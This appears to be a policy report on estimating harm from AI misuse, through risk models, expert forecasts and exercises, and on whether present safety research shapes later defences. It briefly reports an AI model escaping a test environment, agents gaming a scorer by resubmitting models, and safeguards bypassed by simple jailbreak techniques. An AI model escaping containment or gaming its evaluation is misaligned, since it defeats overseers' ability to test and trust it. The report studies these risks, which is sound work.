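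However, forecasters made the opposite mistake about how much AI would help people in a laboratory. Before Hong and colleagues published their trial of novices, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict its results. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report a median forecast that 27% of the AI group would complete the three central tasks, but only 5.2% did. The virologists' median forecast was the least accurate, at 40%, and the superforecasters' was the most accurate, at 16%. The groups were small, so these differences may not be reliable.

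Parry and colleagues note that AI's benchmark results, by contrast, have exceeded most forecasters' near-term expectations. But because forecasters overestimated how much the models would help people in practice in this one trial, past underestimates of benchmark performance are not enough reason to raise a forecast of harm.

The experts' conditional forecasts do not fit well with later ones. If matching the virologists raised the chance of an epidemic to 1.5%, forecasters should have given a similar figure after o3 did so. But the 77 people in the survey about the trial gave a median of 0.3% for 2028, even though their question also covered outbreaks causing $1 trillion of damage. The two panels had different members, and some forecasters may not have known about o3's result. Still, the gap is a reason to doubt that the virology test matters as much as the 2025 panel expected.

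The trial changed opinions only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the group's median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Forecasters also said that if a repeat with newer models found 25% success with AI and 5% without, their estimates would change, with the median rising only from 0.3% to 0.7%. This small rise seems reasonable, since an attacker has to do much more than complete three laboratory tasks.

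### Splitting harm into attempts, success and damage

Instead of asking for a single probability, a forecaster can break the harm into parts and estimate each one. The result is called a risk model (a calculation, not an AI model). In Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the research organisation SaferAI describes nine of these, for crimes ranging from simple phishing to espionage by states. Each uses the same formula:

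annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers first used police, government and industry figures to estimate each factor for a world without useful AI. To estimate an attack's chance of success, they divided the attack into steps, such as getting into a network and moving between its computers, and multiplied the chances of completing each step given success in the previous one.

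The researchers then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve particular benchmark tasks. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, they used a Delphi study, in which nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their differences and estimated again. Because each expert had to supply about 50 estimates for that scenario alone, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts for the other eight scenarios. A computer then drew a value for each factor from the range of estimates, multiplied the values together and repeated this many times to produce a range for the annual harm.

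With the best AI of late 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Part of the fall also comes from the method, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates. Those ranges left out some of the costliest outcomes, which lowered the average. In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, the humans expected much larger increases. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

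In the nine models used to estimate future harm, attackers can use everything the AI can do. The suggested adjustment for safeguards is to multiply the estimate by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. For a capable open-weight AI, that chance is close to 1, so defenders have to reduce one of the other factors in the estimate instead. The nine models also leave out any new defences, so their estimates of future harm are probably too high.

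### A worked example

Suppose criminals make 200 serious attempts a year against a country's hospitals, 2% of them succeed, and each success costs $50 million. After an AI model becomes freely available, they make 300 attempts and 5% succeed. The hospitals then introduce a defence that halves the success rate.

| | Attempts | Success rate | Damage per success | Expected annual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
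| Without AI | 200 | 2% | $50 million | $200 million |
| With AI | 300 | 5% | $50 million | $750 million |
| With AI and the defence | 300 | 2.5% | $50 million | $375 million |

Under the formula in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), AI adds $550 million of harm a year in this case before the defence and $175 million after it. To bring total harm back to $200 million, the hospitals would have to cut the success rate to 1.3%.

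The success rate with AI is probably the hardest of these numbers to know, so it is worth seeing what happens when it changes.

| Success rate with AI | Harm without the defence | Harm with the defence | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $300 million | $150 million | $150 million |
| 5% | $750 million | $375 million | $375 million |
| 10% | $1.5 billion | $750 million | $750 million |

At $200 million a year, the defence is worth buying if the success rate with AI is above about 2.7%, so the hospitals don't need to know whether the true rate is 5% or 10%. They would gain more from studying whether AI raises the success rate at all.

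### When the inputs affect each other

The example multiplies averages as if the inputs were independent. But a better AI model is likely to raise both the number of attempts and the success rate, and criminals who hear that an attack works will try it more often.

Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out weak, with 200 attempts a year and a 2% success rate, or strong, with 400 attempts and an 8% success rate. If each success causes $50 million of harm, expected harm is $900 million, the average of $200 million in the weak case and $1.6 billion in the strong one. Multiplying the average number of attempts (300) by the average success rate (5%) gives $750 million. This understates expected harm by $150 million because it ignores that attempts and success rates rise together, and it hides the even chance of a $1.6 billion year.

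Attackers also respond to defences. If halving the success rate led criminals to make twice as many attempts, 600 attempts at 2.5% would cost the hospitals $750 million again. Or the criminals might attack schools instead, which would look like a complete success in a model that covered only hospitals.

A risk model with five inputs has ten pairs of inputs that could be related, and one with ten inputs has 45. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume the inputs are independent, and that estimating all the connections can add more uncertainty than it removes. Murray and colleagues partly address this by linking several factors to the same benchmark results and by taking all the values in each calculation from one expert, so that a pessimist's high estimates stay together. These methods don't capture how defenders and attackers react to each other over time. Keeping the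 model small and updating it often, or watching people respond to a simulated attack, may work better for that.

### Rehearsing an attack

In a scenario exercise, people work through their response to an invented emergency. The organisers choose what they want to test, such as whether hospitals can get enough masks, and write a sequence of events that will strain it. Participants usually play their own professional roles. They receive news in stages and have to decide what to do before they know how the emergency ends. Observers record who made each decision, how long it took and what was missing. In a tabletop exercise, participants only talk through their decisions, while in a functional exercise they carry out some of the work, such as sending a real request for supplies through the usual channels.

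The US health department ran a large exercise of this kind, Crimson Contagion, between January and August 2019. Federal agencies, 12 states and many hospitals took part. In the scenario, travellers brought a new influenza virus from China to the United States, where it infected 110 million people and killed 586,000. The department's draft report that October described confusion over which agency was in charge. It also said that the country couldn't make enough protective equipment and that states had trouble getting the supplies they requested.

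A few months later COVID-19 arrived, and hospitals ran short of masks. The exercise had identified a real weakness, but there was little time to correct it. The organisers had made up the number of deaths in the scenario rather than forecasting it, and COVID-19 went on to kill more than a million Americans. They also had not estimated how likely a pandemic was. Crimson Contagion involved a natural virus and no AI, but hospitals would need much the same equipment after a deliberate release.

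Lessons from an exercise can improve a risk model. The figure of $50 million per successful attack might be based on a hospital losing $10 million a day and recovering in five days. If staff in the exercise need eight days to restore their records from backups, the damage rises to $80 million per attack, and expected harm with AI rises from $750 million to $1.2 billion. The exercise can also show what caused the three-day delay, which an expert's estimate of the total would not.

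Participants in an exercise know the emergency isn't real, and they may be more alert than on an ordinary night. The organisers also decide what the attacker does, so the exercise probably leaves out whatever they failed to think of. Running it several times with different attacks, and letting the attacking team choose its own methods, would reduce both problems but would cost more.

### Combining the methods

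Halstead and Righetti combined a risk model with a survey. Their model breaks the risk of worms into how many groups could build one, how many of those would want to, and how much damage would follow. It implies that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to build elite exploits, expected damage from the first major worm attack would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. They also asked the survey participants to estimate the overall risk directly. The median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled if AI had this capability.

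The participants compared two policies against a baseline of releasing the model's weights immediately without safeguards. One was to keep the model closed and safeguarded. The other was to give vetted defenders an unrestricted version for four months before releasing the weights. The median participant thought each policy would reduce the risk, but opinions differed widely on how much. Several doubted that four months was long enough, and the slow progress of Project Glasswing's open-source fixes suggests they were right.

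GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a simple risk model based on historical cases and expert judgement. In this model, the annual chance of a lone terrorist causing an epidemic might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI enabled an additional 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also did well in a study of how attackers would operate. Experts and forecasters who reviewed the report gave similar median ranges.

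This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the estimates are not independent. The people in the worm survey had read an earlier version of Halstead and Righetti's report, and the biology reviewers were commenting on a figure they had already seen. Each round of the worm survey also had only 17 to 21 participants, so a few of them could have moved the medians substantially. It would be better to collect some direct estimates before showing anyone the model.

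When methods disagree, averaging the results can hide the reason. If a risk model puts the expected damage at $750 million and experts put it at $3 billion, the experts may be thinking of a type of attack that the model leaves out. Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement on how to rank the possible defences can matter more than agreement on the total. A hospital choosing between faster patching and better backups can act if every method ranks backups higher, even if nobody knows the expected damage to within a factor of four. A government deciding whether a release is safe enough needs the total, and should probably use a cautious upper estimate because risk models cover only the scenarios that somebody thought to include.

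### Scoring forecasts of rare events

A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score:

score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Over many events, this scoring rewards forecasters whose probabilities match how often the events happen, but it is of little use for rare catastrophes. If one forecaster gives a 0.3% annual chance of an epidemic and another gives 1.5%, then after a year without one they score 0.000009 and 0.000225, and both look almost perfect.

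Waiting longer does little to show which forecast is right. If the annual chance of an epidemic stayed constant, the chance of 50 years without one would be 86% at 0.3% a year and 47% at 1.5% a year. Half a century without an epidemic would therefore favour the lower forecast by less than two to one. By then, the AI models, the defences and probably the forecasters would also have changed.

Forecasts of average damage are also hard to score when a few attacks cause most of the harm. In the hospital example, suppose that 99 of every 100 successful attacks cost $10 million each and the other costs $4.01 billion, so the average is still $50 million. With 15 successes a year, 86% of years would have no $4.01 billion attack, and the total damage in each of those years would be $150 million. Someone checking the forecast of $750 million after one such year would conclude that it was five times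 too high, even though it was right on average. Murray and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest estimating the extreme cases separately. A forecaster could then publish the chance that damage exceeds $1 billion alongside the average.

Some catastrophes have no useful precedent. A catastrophic cyberattack on the American power grid would leave around 100 million people without electricity for about a week. According to GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, that is about 10,000 times more disruption than from any recorded cyberattack on a grid. A forecaster who extrapolates from these smaller attacks has to assume that large ones follow the same pattern.

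Forecasters can instead build a record on events that happen more often. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050. Experts thought that such an event, if it happened, had a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Forecasts of annual cybercrime losses are easier still to check, because the FBI publishes a figure every year. The median expert expects losses of $50 billion in 2028 and $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid, compared with $35 billion and $46 billion if it is slow. However, nobody can settle whether to score the rapid-progress or slow-progress forecasts until 2030, and the FBI's total also changes when more victims report their losses.

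Skill at forecasting common events may not carry over to rare ones. Parry and colleagues selected the 15 people who did best on 12 questions about the laboratory trial. Their median estimate for a major outbreak was 0.18%, close to the whole group's 0.3%, and they disagreed almost as widely as the whole group did. Correctly predicting how many novices can grow cells is some evidence of good judgement about biology, but it requires little insight into what terrorists want.

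The effect of a safeguard is easier to test than the total harm, because researchers can measure the part of the risk model that the safeguard is supposed to change. They could send disguised but harmless orders to DNA suppliers before and after an update to the screening software, and compare the share that gets through with what forecasters predicted. They could also introduce the hospital defence at a randomly chosen half of the hospitals first, and hire testers to attack both halves. If the testers succeeded half as often where the defence was in place, that would support the estimate in the worked example without the need to wait for a disaster. Criminals could change their methods afterwards, so the researchers would have to repeat the test.

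## How much today's safety research shapes later defences

Safety research done now could affect later defences in four ways. It can protect closed models during the lag before anyone can download the same capability, give other developers methods to copy, warn people early enough to act, or produce external defences that still work after the lag ends. A randomised test at hospitals can show that a defence works, but not how much its inventors contributed, because somebody else might have built the same thing six months later.

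### Protecting closed models for a few months

Research on refusals, classifiers and monitoring has made closed models harder to misuse. In Anthropic's tests, the simple techniques that usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against safeguarded Claude models. TechInformed notes that American and British government testers compared Kimi K3 with closed American models that had their system-level safeguards switched off, although the versions on sale have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits and attacks.

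Classifiers on closed models limit misuse of any one capability for about as long as open-weight models take to match it. But a developer can reuse a good method of building classifiers on its next model, and each new capability starts another period of protection. If closed models gained one dangerous capability a year and open-weight models matched each one six months later, the same method would provide protection for about half of each year.

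### Did Chinese developers copy published practice?

Z.ai is the clearest case of copying. Baptista and Chen report that the company echoed the language of Project Glasswing when it promised to widen access to GLM-5.3 beyond a few launch partners. It also planned an "Open Source Shield" to audit selected open-source projects and provide model access for defensive work. China's draft export ban came two months later, so it can't explain the staged release, though officials may have spoken to the company privately. Z.ai also had a commercial reason to present itself as an answer to Anthropic. The Chinese security company 360 had presented itself that way in June, with an unverified claim that its Tulongfeng system matched Mythos.

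Moonshot's motives are less clear. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro about a week after the government published the draft. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company had removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and practice environments because it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Filtering the data and training a model of that size takes more than a week, so Moonshot must have started before the draft appeared. It may have known that rules were coming. It also had a bad test result to respond to. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

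On Moonshot's internal hacking benchmark, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, and a similar version without the filtering scored 90.5%. The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the filtered model still beat its predecessor, so Moonshot slowed the growth of the hacking ability available to the public without stopping it. Nobody has independently verified these results, and they don't show how quickly further training would restore what the filtering removed.

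Tencent released an open version of its model, Hy4 preview, on 28 August, according to TechNode, and reduced Hy4's cyber functions before releasing it in early November. The draft ban came between the two releases, which is consistent with government pressure. But Anthropic's findings about GLM-5.3 and the PHP2Shell attacks also came in that period, and either could have worried Tencent without pressure from officials.

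Alibaba's decision to withhold its weights looks more commercial. In March 2025, Yoon predicted in *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models* that Chinese companies might eventually restrict access to protect their intellectual property and earn revenue. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* attributes part of the earlier openness to a shortage of chips. A company that can't serve all its customers can publish the weights and let others run the model. Alibaba needs that help less because it has a large cloud business.

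The Chinese government might have acted even without published safety research. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that Chinese leaders tend to tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel vulnerable, so a Chinese model that nearly equals Mythos Preview would be a reason to tighten. *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that the ministry cited national security among its reasons for the draft.

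The three explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What developers would do | What fits so far |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety practice | Use known methods and apply them to customers at home and abroad | Z.ai's staged release, Moonshot's data filtering |
| Government pressure | Weaken mainly the versions that foreigners can download, and restore the functions if the final rules allow it | The timing of Tencent's reductions |
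| Commercial interest | Sell the withheld model or function through their own service | Alibaba's withheld weights |

If China's final export rules drop the ban on hacking tools and developers still go on weakening their models, government pressure was probably not the main reason for the weakening. Training records would show when each company began filtering its data, but only the companies have them. The explanations also overlap, because officials may have learned about the danger from published evaluations.

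Chinese developers follow prominent examples. In ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025), engineers and executives repeatedly credit DeepSeek for their decision to publish weights. But developers and governments can copy a practice without its most important part. China set up a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes in February 2025, but Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that it mainly represented China abroad and did not appear to be equipped to test models. Z.ai's two-week delay was likewise much shorter than the months for which Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

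### When a warning leads to action

Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview are the best example of an evaluation that changed what defenders did, because they led directly to Project Glasswing. Without the tests, Anthropic might have made the model generally available, and attackers and defenders would have started using it to look for software flaws at the same time.

The joint tests of Kimi K3 may have influenced Moonshot, but the company did not mention them in its stated reason. The results were also partly reassuring. NIST reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. When defenders know that a model is weaker than they feared, they can spend their time on something else.

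A warning does little good if nobody acts on it. For example, PHP's maintainers knew about the weakness behind PHP2Shell for two years before they treated it as urgent.

### The latest date to start

DNA screening shows how long an external defence can take to put in place. Work on it began in 2002, and the current American policy takes full effect only in October 2027. The software has needed repeated improvement, but the basic idea has stayed in use longer than any AI model so far.

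If a defence takes L years to deploy and a capability will be common in T years, work has to start within:

T − L years

Suppose a closed model first has some dangerous capability in two years and open-weight models match it six months later, so T is 2.5 years. The deployment times below are only illustrations.

| Defence | Time to deploy | Needed in | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request filter on the closed model | 3 months | 2 years | 1 year and 9 months from now |
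| Law that makes DNA screening compulsory | 3 years | 2.5 years | 6 months ago |
| Rewrite of old software in a safer language | 10 years | 2.5 years | 7.5 years ago |

The filter has the earliest deadline because it works only on the closed model and must be ready when that model launches. Starting late on the screening law or the software rewrite still helps. The law would leave a six-month gap and then protect people for as long as suppliers obey it. The rewrite protects each program as soon as users install the new version, so developers can start with the most exposed programs and isolate machines that have to wait.

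Pilz and colleagues want governments to set up ways for the largest developers to share information about the harmful capabilities they discover, so that less time is wasted before others acquire those capabilities. But a defence that takes ten years to develop would still come far too late if work began on the day of discovery, so the work has to start earlier, based on a forecast.

### The case that present work will matter little

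Sceptics can point out that a safeguard tuned to one model may not suit the next, and that users can strip most safeguards from a downloaded model. AI may also soon do safety research so easily that today's work would have saved only a few months. The best evidence for this last argument is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). It covers ten kinds of alignment failure (model behaviour that developers don't want), including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and complying with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

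For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared what they had learned. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions. The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

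share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 40% to 85% would have closed 75% of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the test scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any one score does not improve. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Their best methods also worked on unseen tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger, which weakens the argument that safeguards have to be reinvented for every model. Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours. At about $4 per agent per hour, this cost roughly $130 in model fees, excluding training, compared with up to $1,200 for one person's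 eight hours.

The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues partly acknowledge. The agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the humans submitted an idea without seeing any results. Anthropic, where the study's senior author works, published a summary comparing the 85% of the gap that agents closed on deception with 20% for humans. But the 20% is an average over the human proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

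In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the gap, close to the 72% the released model reached after Anthropic's full training. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

These are impressive results for problems with ready-made tests. The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* and was later, rightly, given a more modest title. So far, agents have automated the kind of safety research that contributes least after a capability spreads. Most of the ten failures concern how a model behaves towards its own user, not misuse. The agents' methods train the model, so their effects may be as easy to undo as ordinary refusal training once the weights are public. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains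 survive extensive further training.

### What automation may not speed up

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, consider what happens if AI takes over more of the work of building AI. Safety research might speed up less than capabilities research, because safety progress is harder to measure. They found little data on whether safety teams gain as much from AI as other teams do, and recommend that companies start collecting it. They also warn that institutions may not speed up at all. In the earlier example, if faster research brought the capability forward by a year, the screening law would be 18 months late instead of six.

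Errors in automated research may be hard to notice. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tasks with clear answers, such as proving a theorem, from tasks on which human judgement is often wrong, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a future model. AI trained to satisfy reviewers will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. Copies of one model may also share a blind spot. Three checks that each miss a fault 10% of the time will all miss it only 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent, but up to 10% of the time if they share a blind spot.

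Chen and colleagues have already caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, and none of the 39 became a reported method.

This problem seems less serious for external defences than for judging whether an advanced AI is trustworthy, the subject of Bowkis and colleagues' paper. Testers can attack a rewritten program or send disguised orders to a DNA supplier, and will usually find out quickly if the defence fails.

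Even if AI could automate research perfectly, much of the work of putting defences in place would still be slow. AI can draft a screening bill quickly, but legislators still have to pass it and suppliers have to comply. Hospitals have to schedule time to switch off their equipment, and builders have to install ventilation one school at a time. Chan and colleagues note that rapid progress could push governments to act sooner, though it could also push them into hasty rules.

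Whether to wait for better AI depends on how long the research would take without it. Suppose AI that can finish a research project in a month will arrive in 18 months. Waiting would produce the result after 19 months. If people could do the project in a year, waiting would lose seven months, but if they needed four years, it would save 29. Adoption takes equally long whether people or AI did the research. Researchers should therefore prioritise short projects that must be finished before a slow adoption process can begin, such as developing a test that regulators need before they can certify screening software.

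### Getting defences to arrive first

Differential technology development means influencing the order in which technologies arrive, so that those that reduce a risk come before those that increase it. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) suggest delaying or halting risky technologies where that helps, and favouring three kinds of protective ones. Safety technologies change the risky technology itself, as model safeguards do. Defensive technologies reduce its harm without changing it, as external defences do. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as when solar panels replace coal.

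*Differential Technology Development*, co-authored by Sandberg, gives encryption as a clear example of developing a defence before the threat exists. Large quantum computers would break most of the encryption in use today, so companies and governments are already developing replacements. This works because people can foresee the threat and the new encryption addresses it directly, whereas most AI capabilities are harder to foresee.

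Sandberg also explains why speeding up a defence can be easier than holding back a threat. If ten developers each have a 90% chance of withholding a dangerous model, the chance that all of them do is only 35%. But a useful defence needs just one supporter. If ten funders each have a 20% chance of backing it, the chance that at least one does is 89%. (These percentages are invented, and they assume independent decisions.)

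The main objection is that defensive research can also help attackers. Criminals can use a tool that finds flaws, and fraudsters can use a public deepfake detector to improve their fakes. Researchers may also misjudge how others could use what they publish. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later used it to develop a stealth bomber.

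The objection that safety research can also help attackers is much stronger for some projects than for others. Rewriting a program in a memory-safe language gives attackers almost nothing, while publishing a better tool for building exploits may help them more than it helps defenders. For research in between, the order of publication matters, which is why the fix for DNA screening came out before Wittmann and colleagues' paper.

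### Estimating one project's contribution

To estimate what a single project adds, a funder can ask what would have happened without it, how much sooner the defence arrived, and how long it will stay useful. A rough formula combines the answers:

contribution = H × [c × min(s, u) + (1 − c) × u]

H is the harm the defence prevents each year, u is the number of years it stays useful, c is the chance that somebody else would have built it anyway, and s is how many years later they would have done so. Only years in which attackers have the capability count, so a defence that arrives two years early prevents no harm in those two years if the threat is still three years away.

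In a hypothetical comparison, a new filter for a closed model prevents $100 million of harm a year but stays useful for only six months. There is a 90% chance that another team would have built it three months later. Better DNA screening software prevents $20 million of harm a year and stays useful for ten years, with an 80% chance that another team would have built it two years later.

| Project | Contribution | If AI could redo either project three months later |
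|---|---|---|
| Filter for a closed model | $27.5 million | $25 million |
| DNA screening software | $72 million | $5 million |

The screening software contributes more than the filter in the initial estimate because it lasts longer. If AI were certain to produce the same software three months later, the software's contribution would fall by 93%, to less than the filter's. The argument about automated research therefore matters most for long-lasting defences that consist mainly of research. If the screening project also spent two years persuading suppliers to use the software, it would be harder to replicate with AI, and the estimate should stay closer to $72 million.

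The values of c and s are guesses, but near-duplicates provide some evidence about them. Two teams found the PHP2Shell flaws within weeks of each other, so the first discovery probably brought the fix forward by only weeks, even though the fix may protect websites for many years. The same reasoning limits how much credit Anthropic can take for Z.ai's staged release. If Z.ai would otherwise have published GLM-5.3 immediately, Anthropic's example gave defenders two extra weeks.

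A funder should subtract any help the project gives attackers, and should not add up the contributions of projects that depend on each other. If a screening law needed both the software and a political campaign, adding their contributions could count the whole benefit twice. It also helps to record c and s when the project starts, and to ask rival teams afterwards how close they were, because people who have just finished something tend to overestimate how long others would have taken to do it.
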